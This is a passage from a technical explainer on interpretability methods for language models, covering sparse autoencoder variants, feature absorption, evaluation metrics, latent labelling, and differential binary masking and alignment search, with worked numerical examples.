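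At that size, dead latents become a serious problem. A dead latent is no longer active on any input, so it receives no gradient and doesn't recover. Bricken and colleagues had periodically reset dead latents to match vectors that the SAE rebuilt badly. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90 percent of latents died without countermeasures. They started training with each latent's encoder and decoder directions equal, and they added a loss term that uses dead latents to rebuild the remaining error. In their largest SAE, only 7 percent of latents were dead.

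JumpReLU SAEs give each latent its own threshold θ. Encoder values above θ pass through unchanged, and values below it become zero. Suppose a latent's encoder value is 3 when its feature is present and 0.4 when it's absent, because of interference. A plain ReLU lets the 0.4 through. Lowering the offset by 0.5 removes the 0.4 but also reduces the 3 to 2.5. Setting θ to 0.5 removes the 0.4 and leaves the 3 unchanged.

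*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) trains these SAEs with a penalty of λ for each active latent, whatever its strength. For a lone latent with a correct activation a, switching it off adds a² to the squared error and removes the penalty λ, so the best threshold θ is √λ. With λ = 1, a feature of size 3 keeps its full size and a feature of size 0.8 is set to zero. A tiny change in θ usually changes nothing for a given vector, so the ordinary gradient is zero. Across many vectors, however, raising θ does switch some latents off, and the method estimates the average effect from the vectors whose encoder values fall in a narrow window around θ.

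On Google's Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs with 131,000 latents rebuilt hidden vectors more accurately than gated SAEs and at least as accurately as top-k SAEs. Both JumpReLU and top-k SAEs had more latents that were active on over 10 percent of tokens than gated SAEs did. Such latents tend to be harder to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06 percent of all latents.

A fixed k also has a drawback, because some tokens need more features than others. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proposes keeping the n × k largest activations across a batch of n vectors. With k = 2 and two vectors whose activations are (5, 4, 3, 0.5) and (2, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1), top-k keeps 5 and 4 from the first and 2 and 0.3 from the second, so it drops a 3 and keeps a 0.3. BatchTopK keeps 5, 4, 3 and 2. *Priors in Time* (2025) shows that top-k amounts to using a separate penalty weight for each vector, and BatchTopK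 to using one weight for the whole batch. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch rule, since a vector's latents shouldn't depend on what else is in the batch. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK reconstructed vectors better than top-k at every k. Its reconstructions were also closer than JumpReLU's, but they disturbed the model's predictions less than JumpReLU's only at k = 16.

### Feature absorption

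None of these changes affects the preference for one latent over two, which causes a problem when one concept implies another. Suppose the first coordinate of a hidden vector stands for "animal" and the second for "elephant". A text about a cat gives (3, 0), while a text about an elephant gives (3, 3) because every elephant is an animal.

The natural SAE has one latent for each coordinate. A sparser alternative gives its "elephant" latent the diagonal direction, which includes "animal". Its "animal" latent computes the first coordinate minus the second, so it's active for animals other than elephants.

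| Input | Hidden vector | Natural latents (animal, elephant) | L1 cost | Latents with absorption | L1 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (3, 0) | (3, 0) | 3 | (3, 0) | 3 |
| Elephant | (3, 3) | (3, 3) | 6 | (0, 4.24) | 4.24 |

Both SAEs rebuild both vectors exactly, but the one with the gap has a lower loss. It also has a lower L0, so its loss would still be lower if the penalty were on the number of active latents, and under top-k it frees a place for another latent. The "elephant" latent has absorbed part of the "animal" feature. If researchers removed the "animal" latent, they would change what the model does with cats but not with elephants, and they might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use "animal" when it processes text about elephants.

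*A is for Absorption* (2024) looked for such gaps using the first letters of words, where the correct answer is always known, and found them in real SAEs. For example, one latent that seems to mark words starting with S is not active on "short". Absorption was more common in SAEs with more latents and in those with fewer latents active at once. The researchers also found feature splitting, where a concept that has a single latent in a small SAE has several in a larger one. To detect it, they trained probes on one latent, then on two, and so on. Adding a second latent made the probe much more accurate for words starting with L but made little difference for words starting with N.

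Matryoshka SAEs, named after the nested Russian dolls, are meant to reduce absorption. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) puts the latents in a fixed order and trains several SAEs at once, each made of the first m latents for a different m. The loss adds up their errors:

loss = Σ ‖h − ĥ_m‖², where ĥ_m uses only the first m latents

Suppose the smallest SAE contains the "animal" latent but not the "elephant" latent. If "animal" is active for elephants, this SAE rebuilds (3, 3) as (3, 0), with a squared error of 9. If "animal" has a gap there, it returns (0, 0), with an error of 18. The gap now has a price. (If elephants were a large share of all the animals in the data, the "animal" direction would also tilt towards them.)

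According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Matryoshka SAEs tend to be best or close to best at detecting known concepts and selectively removing them, and they still perform well as the number of latents grows. Their nested structure doesn't guarantee that retraining or changing the sparsity will produce the same useful features.

### Measuring an autoencoder

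L0, the average number of active latents per hidden vector, is the usual measure of sparsity. A low L0 makes explanations short but not necessarily meaningful. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited latents could give every possible hidden vector its own latent. Its L0 would be 1 and its reconstruction perfect, but the latents would be uninformative. There is also no single best L0 in practice. In their experiments, more active latents made it harder to describe latents by simple token patterns, but easier to find one that matched a known concept.

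Variance explained measures the reconstruction:

variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average hidden vector. It counts every direction by its size, and small directions can matter a great deal. Suppose the first coordinate of the hidden vectors is always 10 or −10 and the second 1 or −1, all equally often. An SAE that rebuilds only the first coordinate explains 100/101 = 99 percent of the variance. If the second coordinate carries the number of the subject, the model can no longer choose between "is" and "are".

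To test for such damage, researchers insert ĥ in place of h while the model runs, and measure how well it still predicts the next token. The measure is cross-entropy, which is low when the model gives the actual next token a high probability. Loss recovered compares the result with what happens when they replace h with zeros:

loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with ĥ) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

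If the loss is 2 originally, 12 with zeros and 2.18 with ĥ, the score is 9.82/10 = 98.2 percent. Zeros damage the model so badly that almost any reconstruction gets a high score. The GPT-4 autoencoder of Gao and colleagues also scored 98.2 percent, but with its reconstructions inserted, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's computing power. Because the score is an average over ordinary text, it can also be high when the autoencoder fails completely on some rare kind of input.

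Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) argue in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* that an ordinary SAE may learn more about the structure of the dataset than about the network's computation. They instead train an end-to-end SAE to minimise the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions with ĥ depart from its original predictions. In the 99 percent example, this would make the small second coordinate worth rebuilding. They report that their SAEs preserve more of the model's performance with fewer latents in total and fewer active at once, and that the latents are no less interpretable. Even when the predictions match, the later layers may reach them in a different way than before.

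None of these numbers measures whether a person can understand the latents. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single score to guide their work but didn't find a satisfactory one. They instead used a combination of reconstruction error, how often latents are active, toy models with known features, and reading examples by hand.

### From one layer to open suites

SAEs grew quickly in 2024. Anthropic trained one with 34 million latents on its model Claude 3 Sonnet, but Gao and colleagues note that only 12 million were alive. Gao's group found that reconstruction error falls smoothly and predictably as researchers use more computing power, and that larger language models need more latents to reach the same error. Their fits also included some error that more latents would not remove. This may be because hidden vectors contain structure or noise that a sparse sum of directions describes badly.

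Because training at this scale is expensive, much of the research relies on SAEs that companies and academic groups have published. In July 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) released Gemma Scope, a collection of hundreds of SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and 9B. *Llama Scope* (2024) followed with top-k SAEs for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

Their successors, described in *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), combine several of the repairs. They cover every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with 16,000 to about a million latents per SAE. They use JumpReLU with Matryoshka training. The penalty grows with the squared distance between L0, the number of active latents, and a target that ranges from 10 to 150, so training settles near the target. A few also went through a short round of end-to-end training. The suite also includes transcoders, which imitate what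 an MLP computes rather than rebuild a hidden vector. The team writes in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it has made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority but hopes the tools will be useful to others.

No single design has become standard in 2026. Alibaba's *Qwen-Scope* offers 14 groups of SAEs for seven of its Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models; a web summary, *Qwen-Scope SAEs Unlock Actionable LLM Internals*, describes them as top-k with k = 50 or 100. An individual trained *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* on programming text, also using top-k, with 40,960 latents at each of 64 layers. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, a July 2026 research paper, uses BatchTopK throughout.

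### How latents get their labels

A trained SAE is a numbered list of directions. To label a latent, researchers usually collect the passages on which it is most active and look for what they have in common. Bricken and colleagues describe one latent whose strongest examples are all in Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which this latent is active. When its activation is above 5, 98 percent of the tokens are Arabic script, but when it is barely active, only 25 percent are. A label based on the strongest examples may therefore be wrong for weaker activations.

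The latent is also inactive on some Arabic text. In a random sample, it was inactive on five occurrences of the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"), and each time another latent for Arabic script was active. The label "Arabic script" therefore correctly describes text that strongly activates the latent, but it doesn't mean that all Arabic text will activate it.

Nobody can read examples for millions of latents, so language models do most of the labelling. Cunningham and colleagues used a procedure from OpenAI. GPT-4 sees passages that activate a latent and writes a description. A language model then uses only the description to predict the latent's activation on other passages, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual values. The first five latents in one of their SAEs show how much the results vary:

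| GPT-4's description | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of individual names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter W and words beginning with it | 0.55 |
| The number 5, and more weakly some names and nouns | 0.57 |
| Legal terms and references to court cases | 0.19 |

A negative score means the description predicts worse than no description. The fourth label has the highest score, although its latent clearly mixes two things. On average, latents scored higher than neurons, random directions and the directions from two standard statistical methods. The advantage was large in the early layers and minimal in the last one.

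High scores can be misleading too. Gao and colleagues discuss a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" scores well because the word is there whenever the feature is active, but it also wrongly predicts activity on "bus stop". The procedure mostly checks whether a label covers the cases where a latent is active, and does much less to check whether it also covers cases where the latent is inactive. Such over-broad labels become more common as SAEs grow and their latents become more specific.

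A label is a hypothesis about inputs that nobody has examined. As with probes, researchers have to change the latent to learn how it affects the model's output. Cunningham and colleagues found a latent that is active almost only on apostrophes. When they removed it from the hidden vector, the logit for the token "s" fell the most. This fits a more specific label, an apostrophe likely to be followed by "s", as in "let's". Two other latents in the same SAE are active on the apostrophes in "I'll" and "don't".

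## How differential binary masking selects features

Removing one latent, as in the apostrophe experiment, shows what that latent does by itself. But a concept such as the country a city is in may depend on several features together, and then researchers have to find the right set. A group of n features has 2ⁿ possible sets. Four features give 16, and the 768 neurons in a hidden vector of GPT-2 small give about 10²³¹.

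Looking only at small sets doesn't help much. De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, studied an LSTM, an older type of language model, with 1,300 neurons. These can form about 118 billion sets of four. (The paper's own figure of more than 10¹² appears to count each set once for every order of its members.)

Differential binary masking (DBM) turns each yes-or-no choice about whether to select a feature into a number between 0 and 1, which gradient descent can adjust. Researchers judge a set of features by the language model's output after a swap, so they first have to work out what that output should be.

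### Target answers for Paris and Tokyo

For example, the base prompt might be about Paris and the source prompt about Tokyo. The source prompt can be a statement instead of a question. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for separating the attributes of cities, people and other things, uses sentences such as "Tokyo is a large city". The swap changes the hidden vector at the token "Paris". If the base prompt starts with "Paris", this vector is the same whether the rest is about the country or the continent, so one swap has to give the right result for both questions.

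| Features copied from Tokyo | "Paris is in the country of" | "Paris is in the continent of" |
|---|---|---|
| None | France | Europe |
| Country features | Japan | Europe |
| Continent features | France | Asia |
| All features | Japan | Asia |

The answer comes from the source if the prompt asks about the copied attribute, and from the base otherwise. *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (Chaudhary and Geiger, 2024) states the same rule, but an example in its introduction appears to reverse it, giving Europe instead of Asia for the continent features.

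In the second row, Paris is in Japan and also in Europe, which is impossible. If the model derives the continent from the country in a later layer, no set of country features can meet both targets. A failed search may therefore reflect how the model stores its knowledge. Huang and colleagues treat evidence that two attributes can't be separated as a finding about the model.

### One training step with four features

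For each feature, DBM replaces the base value with a mixture of the base and source values:

f = (1 − σ(m/T)) f_base + σ(m/T) f_source

Training adjusts a separate score m for each feature. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the score into a weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 0 keeps the value for Paris, and a weight of 1 copies the value for Tokyo. All features share the temperature T, which controls how sharply the weight responds to m.

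The language model, whose own weights stay fixed, then continues its run with the mixed features. The loss is the cross-entropy against the target answer, added up over the training examples:

loss = −log(probability of the target answer)

Suppose the later layers use four features so that the logit of "Japan" minus the logit of "France" is f₂ − f₁, the logit of "Asia" minus the logit of "Europe" is f₃, and f₄ affects neither difference. We want a country mask, so the targets are Japan and Europe. With every score at 0 and T = 1, every weight is 0.5, so the features are 2, 2, 0 and 2, halfway between their values for the two cities. Both logit differences are then 0. If we ignore all other answers, each target has a probability of 0.5, and the loss is 0.69 + 0.69 = 1.39.

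The gradient for feature 1 is the product of three rates. The loss rises by 0.5 for each unit of f₁, f₁ changes by 0 − 4 = −4 for each unit of its weight, and the weight changes by σ(1 − σ)/T = 0.25 for each unit of its score m. The product is −0.5, so a gradient descent step with learning rate 1 raises m from 0 to 0.5.

| Feature | Paris | Tokyo | Gradient | New m | Weight at T = 1 | Weight at T = 0.1 |
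|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| 3 | −2 | 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

This step lowers the loss to 0.91. Features 1 and 2 move towards Tokyo because that makes "Japan" more likely. Feature 3 moves towards Paris because the target for the continent prompt is still Europe.

The last two columns show the effect of cooling. Researchers lower T during training, which pushes the weights towards 0 or 1 even if the scores stay the same. They can't do this too quickly, because cooling also shrinks the gradient. For a score of 0.5, the rate σ(1 − σ)/T falls from 0.24 at T = 1 to 0.07 at T = 0.1 and 0.001 at T = 0.05, after which training can barely change the choice.

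At the end, the method rounds each weight to 0 or 1. In this example, rounding copies features 1 and 2 and keeps feature 3, which gives "Japan" a probability of 95 percent and "Europe" 88 percent.

Feature 4 remains undecided because it has the same value for both cities. This is normal for a sparse autoencoder. In the SAEs that Chaudhary and Geiger tested, over 95 percent of latents were inactive. An optional sparsity penalty resolves these cases by adding λ times the sum of the weights to the loss. With λ = 0.04, the step above would lower the fourth score to −0.01, and rounding would leave the feature unselected. The penalty has to apply to the weights, as it does in *Can LLMs Faithfully Solve Ontology Engineering Tasks?* (Zhang, Meroño-Peñuela and Simperl, 2026). Penalising the size of m would instead pull every score towards 0, where the weight is one half.

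The loss given in Chaudhary and Geiger's paper has no sparsity penalty, so a mask can copy neurons that make no difference without raising the loss. At layer 1 of GPT-2 small, their country mask copied 89 percent of the neurons and their continent mask copied 12 percent. These percentages are therefore poor estimates of how many neurons each concept needs.

### Answers that should stay the same

If the training data had contained only the country prompt, feature 3 would have had no gradient, and copying all four features would have met the target just as well as copying the right two. A sparsity penalty removes features that don't affect the answer, but it can't distinguish between features that change the answer for different reasons.

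In *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*, Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023) looked for the parts of Meta's LLaMA-13B that fetch the value of a variable. They gave the model values for x and y and asked it for a result such as x + y. The candidates were all 1,640 of the model's attention heads and MLPs. Each had a mask that could replace its contribution at the last token with its contribution on another input.

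They specified two desiderata, or required effects. If the other input has a different value for x, the model should switch to that input's answer. If the other input has a different operation, such as minus instead of plus, the answer should stay the same, because fetching x is the same task for both operations. DBM is also called desiderata-based masking because of this approach. The table shows how often each mask had the required effect on new addition and subtraction problems.

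| Mask trained on | Answer changes with x | Answer survives a new operation |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | 18% | 91% |
| Changes of x only | 93% | 11% |
| Both kinds of change | 84% | 82% |

The mask trained on changes of x alone selected ten MLPs, mostly in late layers, which probably write the finished result. The mask trained on both selected nine attention heads, mostly in the middle of the model, and one MLP. This second mask also worked on multiplication, which was not in the training data, scoring 84 and 91 percent. These scores count only the first digit of each answer, which is presumably why the unmodified model matches the other input's answer 18 percent of the time.

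Huang and colleagues turned the idea into a general multi-task objective, which mixes examples where the answer should change with examples where it shouldn't. Zhang and colleagues applied this objective to the categories that Qwen3 models assign to things. With Amsterdam as the base and Australia as the source, the model should complete "Amsterdam is an instance of" with "country" instead of "city", but still place Amsterdam in the Netherlands. Across masks and learned directions, the multi-task versions preserved other answers about 8 percentage points more often and changed the target answer about 5 points less often.

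### From pruning networks to swapping values

Differential binary masking grew out of attempts to make networks smaller. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, multiply each weight or neuron by a gate, so a gate of 0 removes it. They add an L0 penalty to the loss, which here counts open gates rather than active latents. Because this count changes in jumps, they make each gate random and train its probability of being open, which changes smoothly.

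Their gate, called a hard-concrete gate, starts from a random number u between 0 and 1:

s = σ((log u − log(1 − u) + a)/β)

z = 1.2s − 0.1, with negative values set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1

Training adjusts a, and β is a temperature. With a = 0 and β = 0.5, draws of 0.1, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for u give gates of 0, 0.5, 0.91 and 1. The second line is what makes exact zeros possible, since σ alone never reaches 0 or 1. The probability that the gate is not zero is

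σ(a − β log(0.1/1.1))

or 77 percent for these settings. Because the formula has a gradient, training can lower the expected number of open gates directly. The sigmoid with a falling temperature is simpler and needs no random draws, but until researchers round it, every feature contains at least a trace of both inputs. De Cao and colleagues warn that even a tiny weight can leak information.

*How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues, 2020) uses these gates to explain a trained model's predictions. Its method, DiffMask, keeps as few input tokens as possible while the output stays about the same, and replaces the rest with a learned vector. A small classifier uses the model's hidden vectors to predict which tokens can be dropped. A variant masks whole hidden vectors.

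To check how well such gates replace an exhaustive search, they also trained the gates by gradient descent separately for each sentence, without the classifier. They used sentences of up to 25 words, which are short enough to try every set of tokens. The gates found a best possible set for 33 percent of the sentences, and their sets overlapped strongly with the best ones. REINFORCE, which samples yes-or-no masks and makes the successful ones more likely, found a best possible set for 9 percent.

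The 2021 work on LSTMs moved the mask to individual neurons. It gave a few neurons at the subject new values to make the model prefer a plural verb instead of a singular one, or the reverse. Changing about five of the 1,300 neurons flipped this preference in 89 percent of sentences. On a similar task, the method took half an hour, while REINFORCE took 3.6 hours, found a larger set of neurons and flipped fewer answers.

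Here training learns the new values together with the mask, so it isn't restricted to values the model produces on real text. Many of the learned values lie close to −1 or 1, the limits of an LSTM neuron's range, and the neurons may rarely take such values in normal use. The flipped verb therefore doesn't prove that the model normally uses these neurons in this way. Setting neurons to zero has a similar problem, because zero doesn't necessarily mean "off". Davies and colleagues, and later Huang and colleagues, take the new values from another input, so the model actually produces each one.

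| Work | What the mask covers | What replaces the masked part |
|---|---|---|
| Louizos and colleagues | Weights and neurons | Zero |
| De Cao and colleagues (2020) | Input tokens or whole hidden vectors | A learned vector |
| De Cao and colleagues (2021) | Neurons of an LSTM | A learned value for each neuron |
| Davies and colleagues | Attention heads and MLPs | Values from another input |
| Huang and colleagues | Neurons of one hidden vector | Values from a source input |
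| Chaudhary and Geiger | Neurons or SAE latents | Values from a source input |

Other researchers mask individual model weights or the connections between components. The meaning of the mask values also varies. For Davies and colleagues, for example, a value of 1 leaves a component unchanged and 0 replaces it. They skip the sigmoid and keep the mask values between 0 and 1 during training.

### Selecting latents with a probe

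Selecting features with a trained probe takes less compute, because it doesn't require running the language model once the activations are saved. Huang and colleagues train a probe to predict an attribute, such as the country, from the activations of SAE latents. An L1 penalty keeps most of the probe's weights near zero, and they select the latents whose weight exceeds a threshold. Zhang and colleagues use a similar method.

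Like the probes discussed earlier, this one only measures correlation. Suppose latent A identifies the country perfectly but no later layer uses it, while latent B identifies it 90 percent of the time and determines the model's answer. The probe would select A. In DBM, copying A has no effect on the output, so its gradient is zero, while B has a gradient whenever copying it makes the target more likely. DBM takes more compute than the probe because it has to run the rest of the model on every training pair and compute gradients through it.

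In both of these studies, a probe selects the SAE latents, while DBM selects the neurons. If the latents do worse, the cause could be the latents themselves or the selection method. Chaudhary and Geiger remove this ambiguity by using DBM to select both latents and neurons.

### Learning the directions as well

DBM can only choose among the features it receives. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns new directions. For a single hidden vector, both methods compute

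h_new = h_base + P(h_source − h_base)

If DBM works on neurons, P is a diagonal matrix with the weights σ(m/T) on the diagonal, so each neuron changes separately. In DAS, P = RᵀR, where R holds the k learned directions as its rows, as before. The loss is again the cross-entropy against the target answer y, this time minimised over R:

loss = −log(probability of y when h_new replaces h_base)

In the earlier network that computes "p and q", no mask over the two neurons copies p correctly for every pair of inputs, whereas the tilted direction for p does. Swapping only the first neuron fails when the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). Copying both neurons gives the right answer for that pair, but it also copies q. When the base is (1, 0) and the source is (1, 1), the answer should stay False, and copying both neurons makes it True.

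This flexibility makes the search space much larger. In Qwen3-8B, a mask over neurons has 4,096 scores, one for each number in the hidden vector. In one DAS setting that Zhang and colleagues report, R has 1,024 directions and so contains about 4.2 million numbers. With that many numbers to adjust, DAS might find directions that change the answer even in a network that has learned nothing. Geiger and colleagues tested this on networks with random weights, which were right only half the time. DAS could not raise the interchange intervention accuracy above chance in small networks, but it could when the hidden vector was far larger than the 16-number input.

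Researchers must also choose k by hand, whereas training determines the size of a mask. Chaudhary and Geiger combine the two methods by learning a full rotation and a mask over the rotated directions together. They use DAS to show how well any set of directions could do, and masks over neurons and SAE latents to show how close existing features come to that level.

### Rounding, duplicates and the choice of pairs

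A mask can work well before its weights are rounded to 0 or 1 and fail afterwards. Suppose one feature carries both the country and the continent, with a value of 0 for Paris and 4 for Tokyo. The model outputs "Japan" if the value is above 1 and "France" otherwise, and it outputs "Asia" if the value is above 3 and "Europe" otherwise. A country mask should change France to Japan but leave the continent as Europe. A weight of 0.5 does this because it gives a value of 2. Rounding the weight to 0 leaves the country as France, and rounding it to 1 changes the continent to Asia, so neither meets both targets.

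Lowering the temperature T makes such a compromise harder to maintain. The weight has to stay between 0.25 and 0.75, which requires a score between −1.1 and 1.1 at T = 1, but between −0.11 and 0.11 at T = 0.1. In their LSTM work, De Cao and colleagues add a constraint that limits how often gates take values between 0 and 1. Davies and colleagues found that rounding typically made little difference, which they credit to their sparsity penalty. It is safest to report results only for the rounded mask.

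Another problem is that the mask can leave out a feature the model uses if another feature duplicates it. Suppose features A and B are both 0 for Paris and 1 for Tokyo, and the model answers "Japan" if their sum is above 0.5. Copying either feature's value from Tokyo to Paris is enough to change the answer to "Japan", so a sparsity penalty favours a mask with only one of them. Which one it selects may depend on the starting scores or the order of the examples. Large SAEs are likely to have this problem, since feature splitting gives one concept several latents.

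A mask that keeps only what is necessary can hide parts of the input that the model used. In 2020, De Cao and colleagues trained a small network to decide whether a list contains more 8s than 1s. An exhaustive search for the smallest sufficient input kept a single 8, although the network must have counted all the 8s and 1s to be right over 99 percent of the time. They call this hindsight bias. DiffMask reduces it by training one classifier on many inputs instead of searching separately for each one, and on this task it kept all the relevant digits.

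Repeating the training can reveal some of these arbitrary choices. In one experiment on the LSTM, De Cao and colleagues trained the mask 25 times. Three neurons appeared in every mask, while three others appeared in 32, 44 and 56 percent of them. A single run would not have shown which neurons were optional.

The mask also depends on the input pairs used in training. Paris and Tokyo, for example, differ in country, continent, language and time zone. If every training pair differs in both country and language, and no prompt tests language, only the sparsity penalty discourages a country mask from including language features. Adding the prompt "People in Paris speak", with French as the target, would also discourage this, as would adding a pair such as Vienna and Berlin, which share a language but not a country. Paris and Rome can't show whether a mask copies the continent, because both are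 in Europe.

Such a mask may still pass a test on new pairs of familiar cities. Huang and colleagues therefore hold out whole cities in one test and whole prompt templates in another. Even then, the result may depend on which input provides the values (the source) and which receives them (the base). Zhang and colleagues found that proteins and video games worked better as sources, while national parks and tourist attractions worked better as bases.

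A related method that searches for important connections is also sensitive to its inputs. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) ran it on a copying task with inputs from four frequency bands and found a structurally different circuit for each. Yet the connections specific to one band kept 81 to 97 percent of their effect on the others. The paper recommends extracting a circuit several times, keeping the parts that appear in most runs, and testing each circuit on the other sets of inputs.

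## Autoencoder and mask as one causal claim

When researchers copy a few latents from one input to another, they treat the latents as variables that they can set separately, like the carry in the addition algorithm. Geiger and colleagues work out what has to be true for this to be legitimate. In their account, the sparse autoencoder (SAE) and the mask are parts of one claim, which rests on three premises:

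- The SAE translates the hidden vector into features. Its encoder E does the job of the translation F, and its decoder D does the job of F⁻¹.
- The mask selects the cell of features that corresponds to a variable of the algorithm, such as the country.
- Interchange interventions on that cell measure how well the algorithm fits the network.

In the Paris and Tokyo example, researchers therefore encode both hidden vectors and copy the latents that the mask selects from Tokyo's code into Paris's code. They then decode the result before the model continues its run.

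The paper's summary table lists differential binary masking (DBM) under feature learning, next to SAEs and distributed alignment search (DAS), although DBM only selects features. The text describes it more accurately as a method for matching features to variables once a feature space exists. The difference matters when a test fails, because training the mask for longer won't help if no set of latents separates the country from the continent.

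Geiger and colleagues say that DBM works with any translation that is bijective and differentiable. Bijectivity is the harder requirement to meet. In practice, only the decoder has to be differentiable, because the codes of the two inputs stay constant while the mask trains, so no gradient passes through the encoder.

### Exact reconstruction is not enough

According to Geiger and colleagues, an SAE counts as a bijective translation if its reconstruction error is zero. They add that the error is never zero in practice, so real SAEs are only approximate translations. This suggests that better reconstruction would eventually make the premise true, but it wouldn't, because reconstruction and intervention depend on different equations:

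D(E(h)) = h, for every hidden vector h

E(D(f)) = f, for every code f that an intervention creates

Zero reconstruction error guarantees only the equation for h. The equation for f means that if a researcher sets a latent to some value, the latent still has that value after decoding. Geiger and colleagues use this equation to cancel the translation with its inverse when they prove that interventions on translated features correspond exactly to interventions on the network. A rotation satisfies both equations, whether it comes from DAS or from principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions in which data vary most.

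A very small SAE shows how the equations can come apart. Suppose the hidden vector is a single number x, a temperature in degrees Celsius, and the SAE has two latents:

f₁ = ReLU(x)

f₂ = ReLU(−x)

x̂ = f₁ − f₂

So f₁ is the number of degrees above freezing and f₂ the number below. The reconstruction is exact for every x, and no other code that rebuilds x from these two directions has a lower L1 penalty, so training cannot improve this code further. We now take −2 as the base and 3 as the source, and copy only f₁.

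| | x | f₁ | f₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Source | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Base with f₁ from the source | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| The same vector, encoded again | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The patched code (3, 2) would mean three degrees above freezing and two below at the same time. It decodes to 3 − 2 = 1, and the encoder turns 1 into (1, 0). The latent we set to 3 drops to 1, and the one we left alone drops from 2 to 0.

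These latents break both rules for modular features. If we start from −2, set f₁ to 3 and then set f₂ to 2, we end at −1. In the opposite order we end at 1. Setting f₁ to 3 once gives 1, but doing it twice gives 3.

This happens because at least one latent is zero in every code the encoder returns. A bijective translation would also have to reach the codes where both latents are positive, since every combination of values in a causal model is a possible setting of the variables.

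This can change the result of a test. Suppose the later layers output "warm" if x is above 2, and the proposed algorithm outputs "warm" if f₁ is above 2. The two agree on every temperature, so the algorithm describes the network correctly on every ordinary input. After the swap, however, the algorithm predicts "warm" because f₁ is 3, while the later layers receive x = 1 and don't output "warm". This mismatch lowers interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

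We can repair the example by treating f₁ and f₂ as one feature and always copying them together. The patched code is then (3, 0), which decoding preserves. Geiger and colleagues merge a similar pair into one variable as a step toward a simpler model of a network that finds the larger of two numbers. The pair consists of the neurons ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), which are never both positive. Because these are real neurons, though, an intervention could set them to 3 and 2, and the network would keep both values. An SAE's latents, by contrast, exist only in the code, and decoding combines them. In a large SAE, merging every pair of latents that exclude each other could also produce features too broad to be useful.

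### More latents than dimensions

The temperature example has two latents for one dimension, and real SAEs have the same imbalance on a larger scale. To see what follows, let wᵢ be the encoder's direction for latent i and vⱼ the decoder's direction for latent j. Adding an amount δ of latent j to the hidden vector changes the encoder's value for latent i, before any ReLU or threshold, by

δ(wᵢ · vⱼ)

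Every latent keeps its value whatever happens to the others only if wᵢ · vⱼ is 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise. With M latents, these dot products would have to form the M × M identity matrix, which has rank M. But the vectors have d coordinates, so the matrix of their dot products has rank at most d. An SAE with more latents than dimensions therefore can't satisfy the condition for all of them.

In the temperature example, wᵢ and vᵢ are both 1 for the first latent and −1 for the second. Copying f₁ adds 3 to x. The encoder's value for the first latent rises from −2 to 1, and its value for the second falls from 2 to −1, which ReLU turns into 0. This gives the code (1, 0) in the table.

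An encoder can also fail when the hidden vector does determine the code. In the colour example, for instance, the simple ReLU reader recovered red and green at half strength. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that an encoder with one linear step and one nonlinear function cannot recover every sparse code, even where the theory of sparse recovery guarantees that some method can. The linear step produces M numbers from only d, so its outputs cover a small part of the space of codes.

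The theorem is a worst-case result. It covers all codes with up to K active features, for any K of at least 2, and doesn't establish how often a trained SAE gets a code wrong. In experiments on synthetic data and on GPT-2, O'Neill and colleagues found that encoders with more layers recovered codes better and gave more interpretable features.

But a better encoder may not be enough. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) compared SAEs with methods that search for the best sparse code separately for each input, and the SAEs did much worse. Replacing the SAE's encoder with such a search while keeping its decoder directions did not close the gap. Closing it also required learning new directions. No encoder could fix the temperature example either, because the patched vector and an ordinary temperature of one degree are the same number.

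### What to do with the reconstruction error

Real SAEs also miss part of the hidden vector, so anyone who patches latents has to decide what to do with the missing part. Let f be the base code, f′ the same code with the masked latents taken from the source, and W the matrix with the decoder directions as its columns. One option is to pass on the bare reconstruction:

h_new = b_dec + Wf′

The other is to add back the base vector's reconstruction error, h − (b_dec + Wf). For a linear decoder, the offsets cancel and leave

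h_new = h + W(f′ − f)

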